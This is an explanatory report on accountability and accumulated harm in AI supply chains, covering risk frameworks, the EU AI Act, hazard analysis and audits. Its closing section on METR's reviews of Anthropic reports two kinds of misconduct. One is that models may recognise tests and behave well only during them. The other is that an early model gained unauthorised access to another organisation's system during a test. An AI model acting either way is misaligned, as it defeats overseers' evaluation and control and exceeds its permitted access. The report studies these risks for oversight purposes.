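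Seeing only part of a system affects how people understand their own jobs. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Under responsible AI guidelines, these engineers were supposed to consider possible harms, but they often felt that this was beyond their power or was someone else's job, either earlier or later in the chain. Software engineers learn to divide a system into modules that others can use without knowing what is inside. This is good engineering practice, but it encourages people to think that they are responsible only for their own module. Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but they explain how conscientious people can come to hold it.

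Widder and Nafus recommend asking people what they owe to those just before and after them in the supply chain, since nobody can see the whole system. This would help with the missing page, because the software firm could tell the chain how often extraction fails. It would help less with harm that appears only when someone combines the records of many customers.

Responsibility also needs to go to someone who can act on it. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warns that the company dealing directly with customers, perhaps a small business, may lack the power, access or skill to fix a fault in a model it rents. He recommends that regulators require information to pass in both directions, so that deployers learn how a system was built and suppliers hear about its failures. Contracts can require this exchange, but they often leave deployers with the risk instead.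 Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, note that a powerful provider can impose terms that disclaim its responsibility. A rejected applicant usually has no contract with any company in the chain.

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm. Recourse stops it, repair restores the injured person's earlier position, reparation compensates them, and prevention keeps the harm from happening again. If the software firm fixes its extractor, it stops the harm to future applicants but does nothing for people the chain has already rejected because of the extractor. Reassessing their applications would be repair, and compensating them for lost wages would be reparation.

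They illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical case. A company updates its speech-to-text model, which improves on average but gets worse at recognising a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The errors enter patients' records, which another company's tool uses to estimate the risk of sepsis. The tool misses some high-risk patients, and several hospitals stop using it. Its maker loses the contracts and may not know that the speech-to-text company exists.

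A remedy has to be technically and legally possible, and the companies involved must agree to it or have no choice. Hopkins and colleagues argue that the structure of the market affects both conditions. A company that owns the whole chain can find and repair a fault more easily, but has little reason to admit the fault exists. In a market of independent companies, a hospital can replace the sepsis tool, but the new one may read the same faulty records. The reasoning is plausible, but the sepsis case is invented, so it can't show how often either problem occurs.

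### Whom experts hold responsible

The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* considered developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for its risks, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible) for each of 24 risks. The developers received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all of the risks, and the governing bodies received similar ratings on most. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

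The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the group's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They agreed most about who had primary responsibility and least about who fell in the middle of the scale. The study is inconsistent on some of those middle cases. In one place it describes companies that supply computing power and data as having comparatively low responsibility, and in another as having moderate to high responsibility.

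The study also explains why the actors with the most responsibility may not act on it. A developer that slows down to make its system safer bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. The software firm faces the same problem when a check costs it 100 and two-thirds of the harm the check would prevent falls on people who aren't its customers.

These ratings are good evidence of what specialists in AI risk expect, but they don't establish who is to blame for any particular harm. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, and each rated only the risks they knew about. More importantly, the definition of responsibility combined an actor's obligation to deal with a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm. A developer could therefore receive a 5 because it was best placed to prevent a harm that others cause.

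## Risk frameworks that cover the whole lifecycle

A lifecycle risk framework is a set of procedures for finding, measuring and reducing risk at every stage of a system's life. Governments and standards bodies have published several. A framework that covers every stage but deals with each one separately may miss harm that accumulates, unless someone is required to assess how risks from different stages combine.

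The hiring tool's two faults provide a simple test. The extractor and the model update each lower every score by 4 points, and the chain rejects anyone below 60. Suppose 300 applicants should have scored 60 to 63, and 500 should have scored 64 to 67. Either fault alone causes 300 wrongful rejections, but both together cause 800. An organisation that assesses the faults separately will expect only 600.

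### NIST's four functions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) as a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI. Its central chapter, *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Governing means training staff, assigning responsibilities and setting policies, including for how to retire a system safely. Mapping means describing the system's purpose, the people it may affect and all its components, including any from other companies. The organisation should then know enough to decide whether to build or use the system. Measuring means testing the system before deployment and regularly afterwards. The organisation should start with the most significant risks and record any it can't or won't measure. Managing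 means deciding what to do about the results. Organisations may choose the parts that suit them, and NIST warns against treating its framework as a checklist.

The chapter describes accumulation well, explaining that people in charge of one part of the lifecycle often can't see or control the others, and that later decisions can undermine earlier good intentions. But the procedures mostly deal with one risk at a time. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and mapping includes estimating both for each impact the organisation identifies.

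Assessing faults separately works well when they are rare and independent. Suppose each of the hiring tool's two faults has a 10% chance of being present in a given year, and that each causes 300 wrongful rejections alone, but the two cause 800 together. Separate assessments give an expected harm of 30 wrongful rejections a year for each fault, or 60 in total. If the faults are independent, the true figure is only slightly higher, at 62, because both are present in only one year out of a hundred. But if a rushed software release would cause both, they occur together one year in ten, and the expected harm is 80.

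The manage function comes closest to requiring a combined assessment. Under it, organisations should document the risk that remains for customers and users, which the framework defines as the sum of all unmitigated risks. A sum correctly measures aggregation, but it is too low when faults compound and too high when they overlap. An organisation could treat two faults occurring together as a separate event, but twenty possible faults make 190 pairs, and the organisation has to choose which to examine.

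NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The current version includes a goal for workforce diversity and a separate item on testing systems for fairness and bias. The instruction clearly affects the workforce goal, but it needn't affect the testing item.

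### International standards and OECD guidance

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI in general. Like the older ISO standards for quality and information security, it sets requirements for a management system. The organisation adopts a policy, decides how much risk it will accept, assesses its AI risks and chooses controls to reduce them. It compares those controls with a standard list and must justify omitting any control on it. It repeats the assessment at planned intervals and after significant changes. An outside body can certify that the management system meets the standard.

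Some of the controls cover suppliers and the division of responsibilities between organisations. A table on NIST's website matches them with NIST's own items on failures in other companies' data and AI systems. These controls would give the software firm a good reason to ask the AI company for notice of model updates. But the risk assessment again considers the consequences and likelihood of each identified risk, and a certificate covers only the organisation that holds it. The AI company, the software firm and the supermarket chain could all be certified without anyone having examined the system they form together.

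ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is a guide to assessing how a particular AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. It covers intended uses and foreseeable misuse, and advises on when to assess, what to record and when to repeat the assessment. An assessment that starts with the people affected can help an organisation notice when several small problems fall on the same person. However, the document only makes recommendations, so it does not require organisations to look for this pattern.

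The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, arranges risk management much as NIST does. Its 2023 guidance has four steps: define the context, assess the risks, treat them, and govern the whole process. Its AI principles, which governments updated in 2024, recommend managing risk in each phase of the lifecycle and cooperating with suppliers and users where appropriate. Such cooperation could reveal how risks combine, but the principles don't bind companies or call for a joint assessment.

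### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its duties for high-risk systems include judging risk as a whole. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment among the high-risk uses. In the Act's terms, the provider of a system is the organisation that puts it on the market under its own name, so the software firm is the provider of the hiring tool. The AI company is the provider of a general-purpose model and has separate duties.

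| Article | Who has the duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risk throughout the system's life, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10 | Provider | Use relevant and representative data, and examine them for bias |
| 15 | Provider | Make the system accurate, robust and secure, and limit harmful feedback loops |
| 17 | Provider | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data, changes and staff responsibilities |
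| 25 | Companies that change a system, and their suppliers | Take over the provider's duties where necessary, and share information |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report risks |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use |

Article 9 comes closest to requiring someone to combine risks. The software firm must judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. Even if each 4-point fault is acceptable by itself, the firm would still have to consider a tool that has both. The Act prescribes no method for this judgement, so a firm could add up its separate estimates and miss 200 of the 800 wrongful rejections. The article also covers only risks that the firm can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. It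 might well not cover an applicant's rejections by nine other employers, unless the firm supplied their tools too.

The firm must also consider how the Act's requirements affect one another. For example, deleting data to protect applicants' privacy might leave the firm unable to detect discrimination. This duty concerns interactions between protective measures rather than between faults.

The Act deals more directly with reinforcement. If a system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires providers to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A firm that retrains its tool once a year and sells the result as a new version might argue that this rule doesn't apply. Article 10 would still require it to examine the new training data for bias, particularly where earlier outputs have influenced that data.

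Checking for bias can require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or health. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lets providers and deployers use such data for this purpose when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, won't work. Deployers didn't have this permission before. But nobody may pass the data to another party, so the chain couldn't send its applicants' ethnicity to the software firm for a joint analysis. The two could presumably compare summary figures, which would let them multiply the ratios from the résumé screen, interview and trial shift, but not trace what happened to particular people.

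Under Article 25, if the chain turned a general-purpose chatbot into a résumé screener, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. The amended article would then require the chatbot's maker to give the chain technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless the maker had clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Such a statement in the maker's terms could leave the chain with all of a provider's duties but little of this information.

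A different rule in the same article covers the rented model in the original example. The software firm and the AI company must agree in writing on the information, access and help the firm needs to comply with the Act. Since the firm has to judge overall risk, it could reasonably demand notice of model updates. The amendment also allows authorities to fine companies that break either of these information-sharing rules.

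After release, information should flow back to the software firm under Articles 26 and 72. The chain has to monitor the tool and tell the firm about risks. The firm has to analyse data from all its customers, including, where relevant, how the tool interacts with other AI systems. A firm with ten customers could use this analysis to find applicants whom all ten reject, although the Act doesn't specifically mention such a check.

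Supervision is also divided. Because a separate firm builds the hiring tool, national authorities will normally supervise the tool while the EU's AI Office supervises the model. If the AI company built the tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both. The regulators must cooperate, but they may still miss a fault that arises from the interaction between the model and the tool.

### When the EU duties begin

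These high-risk duties don't apply yet. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that the duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but that was the original date for systems such as the hiring tool. The European Union postponed it through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which legislators adopted on 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal on 24 July. The amendment came into force three days later, just before the old deadline.

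The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers AI in employment, but warns organisations not to treat it as a general pause in regulation.

The legislators blamed the delay partly on late technical standards. A harmonised standard turns the Act's general duties into detailed specifications, and the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the duties it covers. Apparently only one was available by October 2026. National supervision and conformity assessment were also behind schedule. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive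 and the changes mostly cosmetic. The extra sixteen months give standards bodies time to explain how to judge overall risk, but don't oblige anyone to do so. The Commission's guidance on monitoring after release, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first group of duties applies.

The delay also matters because, if the software firm puts its tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only once the tool's design changes significantly after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) The rule doesn't specify whether a series of small changes can count as a significant one. A firm that altered its prompt, extractor and model a little every month might claim that no single change was significant, even if the tool had become very different.

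### Working backwards from the harm

System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, is better suited to finding combined risks. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set it out in a 2018 handbook. It starts with the losses an organisation wants to prevent and works back to the decisions that could cause them. Rismani and colleagues adapted it for AI as a four-step method called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

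The analyst begins by listing possible losses, which can involve anything the people affected value. The guideline recommends four to six losses and never more than ten. For the hiring tool, good applicants might lose a fair chance of a job, applicants might lose their privacy, and the chain might lose good supervisors. The analyst then decides which parts of the system to include, based mainly on what its designers can control, and lists hazards that could lead to the losses. One hazard is that the chain rejects people because of scores that no longer mean what they meant when it chose the cut-off.

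Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. Downward arrows show instructions and constraints, and upward arrows show the information that comes back. The AI company chooses the model version, the software firm writes the prompt, and the chain's personnel manager sets the cut-off. The diagram also records what each party believes about what it controls. For instance, the manager may believe that a score of 60 still separates promising applicants from the rest.

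An AI system's place in this diagram depends on how people use it. A recruiter who reads every file and treats the score as advice is in control. But if the chain forbids recruiters to open files below the cut-off, the tool controls the recruiters, even if its manual describes it differently.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. The results for the manager's decision about the cut-off are as follows.

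| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The manager leaves the cut-off at 60 after an update lowers every score |
| Someone takes it wrongly | The manager raises the cut-off to 65 to save time, without checking whom this excludes |
| Someone takes it at the wrong time | The manager corrects the cut-off in September for an update that came in June |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A temporary cut-off of 70 for a busy season stays in place all year |

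In the last step, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen. The manager might leave the cut-off at 60 because the software firm never announced the update, or because the tool doesn't report that it has lost part of a file. She might also think that a score of 60 always means the same thing. PHASE considers the usual causes, such as missing information, mistaken beliefs and technical faults, and adds changes in the AI system's capabilities that outpace the existing safeguards.

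The analyst can turn these findings into requirements. For example, after every change to the model, prompt or extractor, the software firm could rescore the same 500 old applications and warn the chain if the average has moved by more than 2 points since the chain chose its cut-off. If the firm compared each version only with the previous one, five updates that each lowered scores by 1 point would produce no warning. Comparing them with the version in use when the chain chose its cut-off would produce a warning at the third update.

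### What a stage-by-stage checklist misses

A checklist for each stage might show that the data are representative, the extractor reads 98% of files, the model is accurate and a manager has approved the cut-off. Even if all of this is true, the software firm might not tell the chain which files the extractor failed to read, and the chain might not tell the firm whom it rejected. The control diagram shows this gap because it has no arrow between the extractor's error log and the person who sets the cut-off. A list made separately for each stage is unlikely to include the gap unless someone has already found it.

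Rismani and colleagues found a similar problem with the sepsis warning tool for premature babies. An audit of the model alone could find acceptable accuracy and fairness, but a baby could still die because the warning was imperfect and a doctor trusted it too much or misunderstood it. The analysis can trace such a death to missing data, a badly trained model, a doctor's misunderstanding, or a combination of these.

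They also studied text-to-image systems, and found 22 unsafe control actions in preparing the data, 16 in combining the models into a product and 9 in using it. Many involved poor coordination. In one scenario, the safety team has too many reviews to do and delivers its requirements late, so the product team launches with old filter settings meant for another use. Testing the filter by itself might miss this problem, because the filter could be working exactly as designed.

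STPA's diagram contains no probabilities or amounts, which is an important limit when judging accumulated harm. The diagram can show that two faults might combine at the cut-off, but the software firm needs the distribution of scores to work out that they would cause 800 wrongful rejections. STPA also needs people with a broad understanding of the system. The software firm could include the AI company in its diagram, but might have to guess how that company decides to release an update.

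The evidence for PHASE is promising but limited. Rismani and colleagues applied it to three systems: the sepsis warning, an automatic insulin pump that learns each patient's needs, and the image generators. For the insulin pump, the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months. The sepsis study relied mainly on a preliminary meeting and a published paper, and the image study drew on eight interviews and a workshop with fifteen people. The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts. The team then tried the guideline with students and revised it.

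This is good evidence that the steps can be applied to very different kinds of AI. It doesn't establish that PHASE finds more real hazards than a good checklist in the same number of hours, or that organisations which use it cause less harm. A fair trial would have several teams analyse the same system using different methods, then compare their findings with the failures that later occurred. It would also show how much the results depend on the analyst, which Rismani and colleagues recognise as a weakness. They suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists.

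### Tools for some stages and some people

Frameworks describe what an organisation should achieve, but staff also need practical tools, such as questionnaires, software and templates. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 226 such tools and sorted them by the lifecycle stages and people they dealt with. Only 82 (36%) came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective, and those 82 covered the lifecycle unevenly.

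| Stage | Share of the 82 checked tools that address it |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether the system is worth having | 17.1% |
| Formulating the problem | 32.9% |
| Collecting data | 50.0% |
| Processing data | 53.7% |
| Building the model | 59.8% |
| Testing that it works | 47.6% |
| Validating it against requirements | 51.2% |
| Deploying it | 23.2% |
| Monitoring it | 26.8% |

The neglected stages are at the two ends of the lifecycle. They include deciding what "good employee" should mean, at the start, and monitoring, at the end, which is how the chain would discover that scores had drifted. Only three of the 82 tools addressed both the value of the system and its monitoring. An accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office and a fairness checklist from Microsoft were the only two that covered all nine stages. But a tool can cover every stage and still omit the connections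 between them.

The imbalance between roles was greater. Of the 82 tools, 78.0% addressed developers and 53.7% designers, but only 18.3% addressed organisational leaders, 11.0% users and 9.8% affected communities. None of the checked tools helped users judge whether a system was worth having, and only one helped affected communities do so. Many of the tools for these communities dealt with monitoring, which often means people can object only after the harm has begun.

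These figures describe published tools, which may differ from what organisations use. Kuehnert and colleagues left out very general or very narrow tools, tools not in English, and tools meant for governments. They also counted a hypothetical case study as evidence of validation, so 36% is a generous estimate of the share of tools shown to work. A missing tool isn't always a serious problem, since a manager doesn't need a special template to decide not to build something. But the pattern fits the frameworks' weakness, because people who could see several stages have far fewer tools to help them than people who work on one technical stage.

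Chaturvedi and colleagues found related problems in research on accountability for language models. They searched for work from January 2022 to March 2026, identified 4,512 records and included 122 studies, along with 12 regulatory and standards documents. They report four gaps: vague treatment of human oversight, no shared measures of accountability, little connection between technical and governance research, and few tests of whether proposed mechanisms work.

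The lack of shared measures makes combined risk particularly hard to assess. According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, technical researchers measure bias and made-up statements, while governance researchers measure neither oversight nor redress. A software firm can find many published ways to report its tool's bias, but no agreed way to report how often recruiters catch a wrong score or how many wrongly rejected applicants get a second chance. Without those figures, the firm can't calculate how much of the harm from its two 4-point faults the later stages would repair.

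## What audits can and cannot show

An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria. It can supply figures that nobody would otherwise collect, such as how often the supermarket chain's recruiters catch a wrong score. Whether it can reveal accumulated harm depends on which stages auditors may examine and how those stages fit together.

### Who audits, and what they examine

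Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine. Contracted auditors come from outside, but the organisation chooses and pays them. Independent auditors, such as journalists and university researchers, choose their own questions but usually have much less access. A researcher could send the hiring tool 1,000 invented résumés and find that it scores women lower, but she couldn't tell whether the managers' ratings, the general model or the prompt caused the difference. An internal auditor could open all the software firm's files, but would report to people who want to sell the tool. A regulator can have both independence and access if the law provides for it.

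*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides audits by what they examine. A governance audit examines the organisation that provides a model, a model audit examines the model before its release, and an application audit examines a product built on it. The paper recommends doing all three and passing the results between them. For the hiring tool, a governance audit might show that the AI company doesn't announce its updates. A model audit might show that the new version marks down part-time work, and an application audit might show that the extractor loses certificates. But only someone who tested the whole tool with the chain's cut-off would find that the two faults compound.

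Auditing the model alone is particularly risky with AI agents, because the software around the model affects what it can do. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, warned in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. She also said that testing a complete agent is still expensive.

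### An internal audit, step by step

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a five-stage internal audit for a company to complete before it launches a product. The paper illustrates the audit with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants software to screen for child abuse, and the other wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles.

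In the scoping stage, the auditors ask what the system is for, whom it could affect, and whether it fits the company's stated principles. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment with help from outside experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The auditors also look for similar systems elsewhere to learn what went wrong with them. Because that is the purpose of the search, the procedure doesn't require anyone to ask whether applicants will face the same hiring tool at nine other employers, though someone could ask at this stage.

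In the mapping stage, the auditors record who built what, draw a map of the system and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each failure. The photo booth might fail people with autism, or people from cultures where it isn't customary to smile for photographs. False alarms from the child abuse tool could separate families, and missed cases could lead to a child's death.

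Mapping offers the best chance of finding accumulated harm. Raji and colleagues, following Nancy Leveson, warn that decisions that are each correct in their own context can cause trouble when they interact. An auditor who interviewed the engineer in charge of the extractor and the engineer in charge of the model might find that each considers a 5-point error acceptable and that neither has allowed for the other's error.

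The auditors then use a checklist to collect the documents the developers should have written. The main ones are datasheets, which describe where the data came from, and model cards, which describe how well a model works and for whom. If a document is missing, the auditors can have the team write it. These records help trace propagation, because a datasheet would show that the hiring tool learned from managers' ratings. But the software firm's auditors can't order the AI company to write anything.

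In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they listed. Raji and colleagues suggest testing combinations of personal characteristics, because the harm to people who belong to two groups may be more than the sum of the harms to each. But they don't apply this reasoning to combinations of faults. Their risk chart rates each failure as high, medium or low according to its likelihood and severity. Two faults that each score 4 points could both get a "low" rating, even though Raji and colleagues observe that in complex systems the sum of many tiny probabilities is what matters.

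A small change to the tests would fix this. Testers who measure each fault separately already have to run the same applications through the tool with neither fault and with each fault alone. To find the interaction, they need only one more run with both faults.

In the final stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on fixes with the engineers. The photo booth company might retrain its model on more varied faces and let customers turn the feature off. The consultancy might delay or cancel the child abuse screening tool. The auditors put all the documents into one file, as makers of medical devices do, so that others can later trace who decided what. Such a file would be valuable wherever many people contribute to a harm. The Dutch benefits agency had no such records for its model's first three years.

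The procedure is sensible, but its two test cases are invented, so they can't show how many harms it would find in practice. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests. They don't specify how close the results for different groups must be for a system to be acceptable. Because the main audit happens before launch, it can't detect harm that builds up through use. Raji and colleagues also recommend testing after launch, which for the hiring tool would mean repeating the tests after each update.

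### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor checks n cases and finds no failures. If each case fails independently with probability p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

So 100 clean cases still allow a failure rate of about 3% at 95% confidence, and 500 allow 0.6%.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Even if the first 100 prescriptions were all correct, the system could be wrong for three patients in every hundred when advance approval ends.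 That risk may be acceptable because the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, but the same schedule would be much harder to defend for heart drugs.

The calculation also makes three generous assumptions. The first is that physicians notice every mistake. If they catch only 70% of wrong prescriptions, the failure rate could be as high as 4.3% after 100 clean cases. The second is that the failure rate is the same for all patients. If only 50 of the first 500 patients have dark skin, the rate for them could be as high as about 6% despite the clean record. The third is that the system stays the same. If the company changes the model after the 300th patient, only the last 200 cases are evidence about the new version, and its failure rate could be as high as 1.5%.

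Weekly samples can be slow to reveal a new fault. Suppose the system treats 400 patients a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and an update causes wrong prescriptions in 1% of cases. Each sample has an 18% chance of including a wrong prescription. Finding the first one would take five or six weeks on average, and by then about 22 patients would have received one.

A clean sample provides even less evidence about interactions with other systems. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines. Some acne creams and some blood pressure drugs make skin burn more easily in the sun. Suppose one system prescribes the cream, the other prescribes the drug, and neither has the other's records. Each could show no harm in a sample of 500 patients. But if only five of those patients used both systems, the absence of harm among them would still be compatible with a 45% rate of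 harm among people who use both. A larger sample would help only if it included more people who use both.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to get an annual bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, but the employer or supplier may pay for the audit. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

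For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may not use such a tool. The paper's title refers to this ambiguity. If the supermarket chain told its recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several, it could decide that it was exempt, even if the recruiters nearly always followed the score.

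Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have stopped using them or found a reason not to publish, since a low ratio on a company's own website would help anyone suing it for discrimination. The study can't separate these explanations.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, who said that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and suppliers, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

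Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mostly on complaints, but had received only two in two years. Some complaints may not have got through, since three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about these tools never reached the department. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they don't know a tool was used.

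Even with full compliance, the audits would reveal little about how harms accumulate. The required audit checks a single tool for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, so it would miss a gap that grows over several stages of hiring. An audit can also combine data from several employers, which can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer's tool passes 50% of group A and 35% of group B, and another's passes 50% and 55%. If both employers have the same number of applicants from each group, the combined rates are 50% and 45%, a ratio of 0.9, although the first employer's ratio is 0.7.

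### Pressure on auditors

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people who work with AI in companies in Ireland and the UK. Two of them mentioned that auditors can face financial pressure to approve a client's compliance. According to the interviews, companies also sometimes discuss findings with an auditor before the official report exists, which gives them a chance to influence what it includes. Employees can have a personal reason to influence it too, because their bonuses may depend on getting the certificate.

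None of the 15 participants was listed as an auditor, and some of these accounts concerned information security certificates, so the study is weak evidence of how often AI auditors give in to pressure. A much more common concern, described by ten participants, was having to trust that other companies were compliant. One problem was that even visiting a supplier couldn't confirm how it really worked.

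There is stronger evidence from outside AI that the way auditors are paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

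The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most. Rechecking an audit would be harder for AI than for smoke, because two auditors can reasonably disagree about what to measure. But nothing about AI prevents a regulator from choosing the auditors and collecting the fees.

### Harms at the start of the supply chain

*The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) argues that audits, impact assessments and certificates mostly begin too late. They concentrate on what happens when people use a system, and on harm to individuals. They generally ignore what happened earlier, such as child labour in cobalt mines, exploitative conditions for data labellers, the energy used in training, and the use of creative work without permission. A system could pass every test of accuracy and fairness and still depend on all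 of these.

One objection is that laptops and search engines depend on the same mines, so these harms aren't specific to AI. Thomas and colleagues accept this but see it as a reason to build on existing supply chain checks, not to leave AI out of them. Their reply is fair, but checking supply chains is an enormous job for an auditor. Intel took more than four years to understand its own supply chain, which had over 19,000 suppliers in 100 countries.

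The emissions from training one model may also go unrecorded, because audits of AI usually examine a particular system, while reports to investors on environmental and social matters cover a whole company. Even an auditor who looked at one training run could honestly call its share of emissions negligible, since the harm comes from many small contributions added together.

Narrow certificates can mislead too. A company could score highly for how it treats its workers while doing serious environmental damage. Fixing one harm can also worsen another. Thomas and colleagues point out that cleaner energy for training may require more lithium-ion batteries, which increases demand for cobalt.

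### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In that section, Anthropic uses eight main claims to argue that the risk of catastrophe is low. For example, it claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that it would probably catch dangerous behaviour in time.

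In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in October that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

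When an audit finds a model safe, the reason matters as much as the finding. Safeguards that work may also keep the next model safe, but if the model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that protection may end with the next release.

The reviewers had limited access, based the review solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues report that its feedback led only to minor changes and did not change their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

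Anthropic's report offers four lines of evidence for its claim that severe, widespread misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. Like layered safeguards, these can fail for the same reason, because a model that recognised tests and behaved well during them could undermine several at once. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

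METR had raised the same concern in March about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from that model's misalignment was "very low but not negligible", but would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used it for weeks without a major incident. Months later, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a test in January. This happened before the model's release, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use, but it shows that an incident can go undiscovered for months. A period with no known incidents may therefore still have had some.

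METR's access has since increased. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove sensitive information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

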